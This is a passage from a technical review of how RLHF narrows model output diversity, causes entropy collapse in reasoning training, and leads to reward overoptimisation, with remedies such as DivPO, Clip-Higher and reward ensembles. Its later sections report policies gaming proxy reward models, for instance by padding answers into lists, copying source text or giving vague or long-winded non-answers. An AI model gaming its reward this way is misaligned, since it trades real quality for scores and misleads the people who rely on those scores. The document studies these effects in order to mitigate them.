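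Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%. The model has written a dozen stories about a lighthouse keeper, the best of which scores 10, and one about a beekeeper that scores 7.5. Ordinary selection trains the model towards the best lighthouse story. DivPO picks the beekeeper story, because 7.5 is above the cut-off of 7 and the model rarely writes one like it. With ρ at 0, DivPO is the same as ordinary DPO.

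In the first experiment, the model had to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model, chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time, and GPT-4o produced only about 38 different occupations in 10,000 attempts. Lanchantin and colleagues counted the distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of all valid answers. When they trained on freshly sampled answers, the average share was 8.5% with DPO and 54.1% with DivPO, at about the same reward-model score. The "45.6% more diverse" in the abstract is the difference in percentage points; the share rose more than sixfold. This task suits DivPO unusually well because any correctly formatted person gets full marks, so a rarer name doesn't lower the score.

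The abstract also reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity, measured on a task in which the model only lists five words that could appear in a story with a given title. This was DivPO's gain over DPO with ρ at 30%, and the average reward of its lists was 6.4% lower. The team then had the original Llama model write a one-paragraph story from each list, 16 per title.

| Model that chose the five words | Distinct words | Reward-model score |
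|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

At the 30% setting, the stories contained 15% more distinct words than with DPO and scored about 2% lower. That is a decent trade, but 15% is far below 74.6%. The measures of story diversity also cover only wording, and Olmo 3's stories became more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied. So the experiment doesn't show that someone who asks for 16 stories would get 16 different plots.

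### Changing what the training rewards

Slocum and colleagues propose giving the two parts of the KL penalty, entropy and cross-entropy, separate weights, a method they call Soft Preference Learning. With α for the entropy and β for the cross-entropy, the training maximises

E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

and the best policy becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α)

Ordinary RLHF is the case where α equals β. When 60% of raters preferred answer A and α and β were both 0.1, the model gave A 98% of the time. If α rises to 1 and β stays at 0.1, A's share falls to 60%.

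The same change weakens the reference model's influence by raising its probabilities to the power of 0.1. If one answer is a million times less likely than another under the reference model and both get the same reward, it is only four times less likely under the new policy. This is dangerous if the unlikely answer is gibberish that the reward model doesn't penalize. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with α between β and 1.

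In Soft Preference Learning, the ratio α/β works like a temperature for whole answers. Unlike ordinary temperature, which acts on one token at a time, it keeps complete answers in the same order of probability as under DPO.

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with both methods and compared them on three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. It beat every sampling method they tried in six of the nine. Quality still fell as α rose, but the text never became mostly nonsense, whereas it did at high ordinary temperatures.

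In mathematics, the benefit of more varied answers depended on the number of attempts. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and more varied models did worse when they had only one attempt. On the hardest grade-school problems, which another Mistral model had needed more than 64 attempts to solve, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, and it reached DPO's final score after 84 attempts. These hard problems were only part of a sample of 200, so the exact margin is uncertain.

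The method also improved calibration. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, DPO gave the model a higher calibration error than the supervised fine-tuned model it started from, but a moderately higher α/β brought the error below that starting level at similar accuracy. The same change to the objective reduced both lost diversity and miscalibration, as expected if concentrated probability causes both.

Other researchers replaced the usual reverse KL penalty with a different measure of distance. According to Lanchantin and colleagues' summary of work by Wang et al., reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the least variety, while forward KL gave the most variety but lower accuracy. However, GX-Chen and colleagues showed that forward KL can also specify a collapsed policy, so using it does not guarantee variety.

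Another remedy is to reward the model for novelty. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) added a small network that predicts how the policy's next token will change an internal representation of the text. The bonus for a token grows with the network's prediction error. The most probable token never receives a bonus, and the bonus for any other token shrinks as the network learns to predict its effect.

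The researchers, who work at Baidu, tested the novelty bonus on four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. For summaries by the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, lexical diversity was 0.40 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.21 after ordinary RLHF and 0.28 with the bonus. The bonus therefore restored only 37% of the lexical diversity that RLHF had removed, though Sun and colleagues present the gain as a 33% improvement over RLHF. It restored less of the semantic diversity lost in the summaries, between 6% and 18% across the four models. Reward-model scores stayed the same or rose slightly, but they came from the reward model used in training, which is a weak check on quality.

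### Asking for several answers at once

Users can also try to recover variety without retraining. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. The prompt can also restrict the model to answers with a probability below 0.10, and lowering this limit increases the variety.

The idea is that a collapsed model gives its most likely reply to each kind of request. A request for one joke gets the stock joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes gets a list that resembles the range of jokes in the training text. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in a large body of web text. With the direct prompt, models kept answering California and Texas.

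Zhang and colleagues also have a theory of why models collapse, which they call typicality bias. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may give a higher score to the more predictable of two equally good answers. With b for the strength of this bias, the reward is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + b · log π₀(y|x)

and putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

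π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + b/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If two jokes are equally funny but the base model gives one twice the probability of the other, then with b at 0.3 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 4 and the more typical joke becomes 16 times as likely as the other. Under this theory, equally good answers earn unequal rewards, so training changes their original proportions. The theory would also explain why adjusting a single temperature largely corrected the probabilities of Anthropic's assistant in 2022.

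To test for the bias, the team used a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, people tended to find the more predictable one more helpful. The estimates of b were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model that measured predictability. This preference may not always be bias, because equally correct answers can differ in other ways, such as clarity, and a clearer answer may be both more helpful and more predictable. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

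Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation either. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly released 70-billion-parameter model. The base model scored 45.4%. With a direct prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore happened before any preference training. Verbalized sampling kept the score at around 30% through the later stages.

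Across several commercial and open models, the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting. But much of this gain may come from asking for several answers, with or without probabilities. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with these average results:

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
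|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for probabilities clearly helped with poems and stories, but for jokes, asking for a plain list gave nearly the whole gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as a simple request for all possible answers, or slightly worse. On a set of simple questions with many valid answers, with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 92.8% with the simple request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Coverage with verbalized sampling rose to 87.2% when the request for probabilities was in the user's message instead of the system prompt.

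Both plain lists and verbalized sampling lowered the quality of the writing, but larger models lost less quality and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Asking the larger models to think step by step before listing their answers improved quality. Long lists were a problem, so the team split them over several requests.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their evidence is that turning off the model's reasoning didn't restore variety, but they didn't test prompts that ask for several answers. The Tulu results show that a prompt can recover part of the loss. A model that writes five jokes in one reply has the first four in its context when it writes the fifth, so it can avoid repeating them, but this doesn't help separate users who each ask for one joke.

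Lost diversity also matters to developers because they train models on text written by other models. Zhang and colleagues had two commercial models write 1,000 mathematics questions, then fine-tuned three small models on them. Without this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training on questions from direct prompts lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions from plain lists raised it to 34.3% and those from the best version of verbalized sampling to 37.5%.

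Researchers were still working on remedies in September 2026, when *Forty Shades of Blue* listed five prompting methods and four decoding methods for increasing diversity. The paper also introduced a training method that uses special tokens to select different modes of answering.

### Entropy collapse in reasoning training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model has to find correct solutions by trial and error. If its attempts become too similar, it stops finding new solutions. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University had this problem when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, and they published their remedy in *DAPO* (2025).

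They started from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a rule gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

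With the ordinary algorithm, entropy fell quickly, and for some problems the answers in a group became nearly identical. The team traced part of this to clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio of the new probability to the old one outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012 in one round. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. Likely tokens can therefore quickly become near-certain, while unlikely ones can only grow slowly, even when they lead to correct answers.

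DAPO's remedy, called Clip-Higher, raises the upper ε to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. The rare token can now rise to 0.0128. The difference compounds, so after ten rounds at the limit, the token would reach about 0.06 under the old rule and 0.12 under the new one. The team kept the lower limit because widening it would let training push rare tokens down to zero. With Clip-Higher, entropy stayed higher and the samples were more diverse.

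The effect on accuracy was modest. The researchers added their changes one at a time and tested each version on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Version | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring answers cut off for length | 36% |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for excessive length | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

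Clip-Higher added 2 of the 20 points. Dynamic sampling, which replaces problems whose answers are all correct or all wrong, added 8. The order of the changes may affect these figures, since dynamic sampling came later and needs groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, which are more common when the answers vary.

The team also removed the KL penalty. They considered this restriction unnecessary because a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point anyway.

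*Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes a longer training effort, uses Clip-Higher and dynamic sampling to address entropy collapse. It reports that Clip-Higher helped retain entropy and reduced premature mode collapse.

### Success over many attempts

Even with such measures, reinforcement learning may reduce the range of problems a model can solve. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

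1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model might solve one problem 30% of the time and a second 2% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second. Its average pass@1 would rise from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported roughly this pattern. It compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. The base model eventually overtook the DAPO model too,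 so Clip-Higher had not prevented the narrowing.

Several of their other tests bear on the cause:

- When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it did slightly better but still worse than the base model. Lost entropy therefore explains only part of the narrowing.
- A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This is another case in which a penalty that should preserve variety in theory failed to do so in practice.
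- Six training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results.
- A model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve but doesn't teach them new reasoning. One objection is that the base models may have been guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one.

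*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) addresses this objection. It introduces a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The DAPO model still scored highly when its reasoning had to pass several checks.

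Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores in mathematics, but it can't easily explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 grade-school problems it had answered correctly, and for 5 of the 6 from AIME. They found the same pattern in programming, where it's nearly impossible to pass all the tests by luck.

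*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that raises both pass@1 and pass@256. The method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This shows narrowing is avoidable. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues, because the teacher supplies new reasoning, and they had already found that learning from a stronger model extends what a model can solve.

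The dispute concerns models of up to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs from early 2025. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result, so their finding doesn't establish a limit on current systems. Narrowing also doesn't show on easy tests. On GSM8K, the base and all post-trained versions of Olmo 3 solved 94% to 97% of problems within 16 attempts.

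### Exploration in training and variety for users

DAPO meets the standard for the third level of uptake, training against an effect, because the researchers name the step, explain that it promotes diversity and avoids entropy collapse, and publish their code and data. DeepSeek has at least acknowledged the narrowing. According to Yue and colleagues, its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper reported a similar trend.

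Other developers may use countermeasures they don't publish. The DAPO team complain that OpenAI and DeepSeek concealed key details of how they trained their reasoning models. The DAPO team's first attempt reached only 30% on AIME, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's model trained from the same base. They suspect that DeepSeek's report left out critical steps, which could include a remedy for entropy collapse.

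There is weaker evidence that developers adopted remedies for the lost variety in the answers users read. Researchers at Meta and Baidu acknowledged the problem and published training methods to counter it, but they tested these on models of at most 8 billion parameters and presented them as research, not as recipes for a company's assistant. Olmo 3's full recipe drops the KL penalty, but not to increase variety.

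The countermeasures in reasoning training don't fill this gap. Clip-Higher preserves entropy in the tokens a model writes while solving a problem, so that it keeps trying different approaches until one earns the reward. Sixteen attempts at an equation can use different methods and all reach the same number, which is what the training aims for. Entropy can also come from different wordings of the same idea. When the training problems are all mathematics, the reward doesn't encourage the model to vary its stories or advice.

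In Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3, reinforcement learning restored little of the Think model's lost variety in meaning and made the wording of answers more uniform on nearly all tasks. The researchers removed the model's reasoning before measuring variety, so the reasoning may have been more varied than the final answers suggest.

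## Reward ensembles: a proposed safeguard and what was used instead

Reward overoptimisation comes from errors in the reward, whereas calibration and diversity can suffer even when the reward is accurate. Past some point in training, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Reward ensembles are a proposed safeguard in which developers treat disagreement among several reward models as a warning. Overoptimisation reduces the answer quality that RLHF is supposed to improve, so developers had good reason to deal with it, with or without ensembles.

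### When the score rises and quality falls

Measuring true quality is expensive because people would have to judge many answers at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI used a model in place of human judges. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the measure of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

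They did this both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, the distance from the original policy has an exact formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of that distance, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

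where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and by d = 5 the whole gain would be gone. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

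Part of the explanation is that the highest of many noisy scores usually owes something to luck. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse and recommends a version of best-of-n that favors the top score less strongly. But if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any rise in the proxy score would be real, so the gold score would rise more slowly but never fall. Since quality does fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have some other shape or that something else is going on. One possibility is that the proxy's errors get larger as the answers become less like those it was trained on.

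Larger proxy reward models and more training data both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Despite its reputation, the KL penalty guarded against overoptimisation no better than ending training early. In these runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the policy stop sooner along the same curve. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

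More data is a slow remedy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a newer version of the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance the policy may travel. Once K passes about log M, the data can't support any further gain. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 10.3 to 12.6, so ten times as many labels would buy about 11% more improvement. The theory behind the formula treats the rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, which is a drastic simplification, but the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

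### Three ways to combine the scores

If more labels bring so little, it makes sense to get more out of the labels one already has. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining the scores R₁ to Rₖ that k reward models give an answer:

- The mean is (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k.
- The minimum is the lowest of the k scores.
- The penalised mean is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the price of disagreement.

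Suppose three reward models score two answers as follows.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 4.0, 3.5, 0.0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Penalised mean, λ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

In this example, the mean ranks B higher because its two high scores outweigh the zero. The minimum ranks A higher, and so does the penalised mean when λ is above about 0.16. Choosing A avoids a mistake if B is a bad answer that two of the models overrated, but it loses the better answer if B is excellent and the third model is wrong. Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.5 in their main best-of-n experiments and 0.1 in at least some of their PPO runs. At 0.1, the penalised mean would rank B higher.

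Taking the minimum score also causes a technical problem, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. If one model scored everything 5 points lower than the others, it would supply the minimum nearly every time and the others would have little effect. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this by adding a term to the reward model's training objective that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

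### The evidence for ensembles

Coste and colleagues kept the gold-model design but used open models and data. Their gold model, which an earlier project had trained on human preferences, had 7 billion parameters. The policy had 1.4 billion, and the reward models in the main experiments had 44 million. Each ensemble had five reward models, which started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, covering 46,000 prompts. They differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

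Human labellers often disagree, so the team also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold scores in best-of-n sampling were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%, or 70% according to the abstract. The team sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The gold score never started to fall under the two cautious rules, and it did so under the mean only when the labels were noisy.

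PPO was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to stop it, which made the policy significantly worse. A weak penalty leaves the policy free to improve, and the ensemble deals with the errors that the penalty doesn't prevent.

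In PPO runs with noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. The policy trained on the mean therefore drifted towards answers on which the reward models disagreed, which may explain why the penalty worked.

Randomly flipped labels are a fairly easy test, though, because five reward models are likely to learn different false lessons from random mistakes. People also make consistent mistakes. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that just copied the first sentences of the article. The researchers on that project thought labellers short of time had preferred copies because copying is a quick sign of accuracy. Five reward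 models trained on those labels would presumably all have rewarded copying, so the variance between them would not have revealed the problem.

### Does disagreement track error?

A reward model can put the chance that people will prefer an answer at 50% either because people are split or because the model hasn't learned enough to predict their preference. Only the second is a reason to distrust the score. An ensemble is supposed to distinguish the two, because well-trained members should all predict about 50% when people are split.

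Gleave and Irving had tested reward model ensembles at DeepMind more than a year before Coste and colleagues published. They made copies of a language model, gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, and fine-tuned it on a different random half of a set of human comparisons of summaries. In most experiments the model had 417 million parameters. The ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, so the reward models had learned something about what people like.

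To test whether the ensemble disagreed more where it was more wrong, the researchers needed to know the correct probability for every pair. They used a model trained on the full dataset to label the pairs, and trained the ensemble on a subset. They then ranked the pairs by how much the ensemble disagreed and by how wrong it was, and compared the two rankings. The best rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Larger ensembles and larger models helped only modestly.

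They also tried using disagreement to choose which comparisons to send to human labellers. From each random batch of 16 pairs, the algorithm picked the one expected to be most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no better than ones trained on randomly chosen pairs.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. If so, there is a trade-off, because staying close to the pretrained model lets a reward model be fine-tuned on little data but also keeps the members alike. They suggest pretraining several smaller models separately.

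Coste and colleagues later got good results from the same kind of ensemble, possibly because they tested it under different conditions. Gleave and Irving measured errors on ordinary summaries, with no policy being optimised towards answers that the reward models overrate. A signal that ranks everyday errors poorly could still detect the extreme ones that optimisation produces. The growing variance in the PPO runs fits this explanation, though neither paper tests it.

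### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google ran the experiment that Gleave and Irving had suggested. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay faithful to the source.

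Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but differences appeared once the team started optimising. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, on both the Reddit and the assistant task. Reinforcement learning drove the reward models' rankings further apart, and the effect was larger when the models came from different pretraining runs.

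The team compared two kinds of five-member ensemble, one with a shared pretraining run and one with a separate run for each member. For the largest models on the Reddit task, answers picked by a single reward model beat those of the supervised fine-tuned policy 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, quality as rated by a larger T5 model often fell when the policy trained on a single reward model. It also fell in many cases with shared-pretraining ensembles, but with separate pretraining it fell only when the members were of the smallest size.

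The results for the combination rules differed from those of Coste and colleagues. The plain mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum performed worst overall, although cautious rules did slightly better for small models on the Reddit task. Most of the differences were small, so how the members were trained seems to matter more than how their scores are combined.

The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could share their mistakes. The team therefore also used PaLM 2 as a judge, since it had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2's ratings showed more overoptimisation in the reinforcement learning runs than the T5 judge's did.

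Even separately pretrained members shared some errors. In one real case, every member gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. An answer C added to the earlier example might score 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9 because all three reward models give long lists high scores. However bad C is, it beats A and B under all three rules, because its mean is 3.0, its minimum is 2.9 and its penalised mean is about 3.0.

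The team looked at what the policies had learned to do when they trained on ensembles of separately pretrained members:

- On the assistant task, about half of the answers came in list form, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. People hadn't favoured lists there, since preferred and rejected answers contained them about equally often.
- On the Reddit task, summaries became about twice as long, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post also doubled. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training amplified that slight preference enormously.
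- On the faithfulness task, summaries became short and vague, with fewer numbers. A summary that claims very little has very little to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of ensembles. Members tend to disagree about borderline cases close to their training data, but far from that data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and optimizing a policy for a higher score will move it far from the data. They conclude, in the paper's subtitle, that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Their conclusion is better supported than the other paper's because they used human preference data and measured specific failures.

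Google's results also weaken the argument that ensembles save compute. Coste and colleagues recommended ensembles partly because fine-tuning five copies of a model takes little compute compared with pretraining a bigger one. But the ensembles that gave the best protection in Google's tests needed five pretraining runs, which fine-tuning copies of one model was meant to avoid.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

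Even an ensemble of fine-tuned copies is hard to run at scale, because every member has to stay in memory during reinforcement learning and score every answer. Five reward models of 70 billion parameters each, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up 700 gigabytes, not counting the policy. Several groups therefore looked for a signal that needed less memory and compute.

An ensemble needs fewer resources if its members share most of the network. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes two ways to do this. In one, all members share a Transformer and differ only in their final linear layer, or "head". In the other, each member also has its own small set of LoRA weights. According to the literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025), LoRA members worked better against reward hacking than separate heads alone.

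In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three heads on a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters and used the minimum of their scores. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell over a long PPO run, as usual. The three heads did about as well as three complete reward models and needed one pass through the training data instead of three. Their performance is surprising if ensembles work because their members differ, since heads that share a backbone should be even more alike than the members Gleave and Irving tested. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their open-ended questions leave more for a model to be uncertain about than summaries do. They tested one small model against a gold model from the same family, so the result needs confirming elsewhere.

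Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, dropped the ensemble altogether. The last layer of a reward model turns a list of numbers e, the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer, into a score. The researchers, most of them at ByteDance, estimate uncertainty from how unfamiliar that summary is:

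U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

M is a matrix formed by adding up the summaries of all the training answers, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b is a scaling factor. In a toy case where e has two entries, the constant is 1, and all 99 training answers had e = (1, 0), M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new answer with e = (1, 0) then gets an uncertainty of 0.1b, while one with e = (0, 1), a direction never seen in training, gets b, ten times as much. The developer can compute M⁻¹ once before training starts, so the estimate takes very little computation per answer.

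This addresses the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified. An ensemble flags an unfamiliar answer only if its members disagree about it, whereas U rises with unfamiliarity even when every reward model would have scored the answer highly. U can still miss a strange answer if the network's summary of it resembles those of familiar answers.

In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, U tracked the gap between proxy and gold scores better than an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, especially on Reddit summaries. The team then trained on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the results. With the same kind of per-answer penalty for both, the policy using U won 64% of comparisons on the summaries and lost 26% against the policy using the ensemble. On an assistant task, it won 39.5% and lost 31%. The full method beat the same ensemble by larger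 margins, winning 77% of comparisons on the summaries and 43% on the assistant task, partly because it also uses good reference answers as a guide.

The comparison also fixed the total number of parameters, which put the ensemble's members at a disadvantage. That seems fair, because a developer with a fixed budget also has to choose between one large reward model and several small ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that the single large model usually does better, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxy reward models do better.

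In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained an ensemble of ten reward models on the same data with identical settings and found that they gave widely different scores to one factual answer about who created Superman. They set the strength of the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its scores, so the policy is penalised more for moving towards an answer that the reward models score differently. They trained 80 policies with this penalty and 80 without, and those with it gave more consistent results. This consistency benefits a developer who can do only one training run. But the policy in the ensemble experiment was GPT-2, a model from 2019. In their tests on Mistral-7B, they estimated uncertainty by prompting a commercial language model for a range of scores instead of using an ensemble.

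### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model and then average their weights into a single network. Training takes as much compute as it does for an ordinary ensemble of fine-tuned copies, but scoring an answer takes only as much as with one reward model.

*WARM* relies on the observation that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay "linearly mode connected", meaning that performance stays good along the straight line between their weights. The average of two such reward models is the midpoint of that line, so it is a working reward model too. Averaging two arbitrary networks would normally produce a useless model, because weights in the same position can have different functions in each network.

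The price is the disagreement signal. Consider two reward models that share a network and differ only in their final weights, w₁ and w₂. Their scores for an answer are w₁·e and w₂·e, and the model with averaged weights gives

½(w₁ + w₂)·e = ½(w₁·e + w₂·e)

which is the mean of the two. When the models differ throughout, as they do in WARM, this holds only roughly. Either way, one number comes out, and nothing in it reveals whether the original models agreed. On the earlier example, an averaged model of the shared-network kind would give B a score of 2.5 and A a score of 2.0, and would pick B.

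That loss may be smaller than it seems, because the plain mean did as well as the cautious rules in most of Google's tests. A more serious limit is that weight averaging requires reward models that share pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that WARM and LoRA ensembles both use only such models. In their experiments, ensembles of this kind gave less protection than ensembles of separately pretrained models.

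WARM is the version of the ensemble idea most likely to have reached a released model. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on Google's family of open models, cites it with two related methods: WARP, which averages the weights of policies instead of reward models, and BOND, which trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling. Because the report describes a product, the citations suggest that Google used all three methods in its post-training. Adoption is probable but not certain, since a citation alone doesn't meet the standard for the third level of uptake.

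### Checking answers instead of predicting approval

Developers had other ways to keep an imperfect reward model in check. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Anthropic split its preference data in two in 2022 and trained a reward model on each half. It used one for reinforcement learning and the other to monitor the results. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Developers can use a monitor like this to decide when to stop training, and it doesn't slow the process. Since both reward models came from the same pretraining data, the gap may have understated the problem.

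A developer can also collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers during training and refit the reward model on them. This addresses the cause more directly than an ensemble does, because the reward model has then been trained on the kind of answers it has to score. Coste and colleagues mention this practice and leave open whether ensembles would add anything to it.

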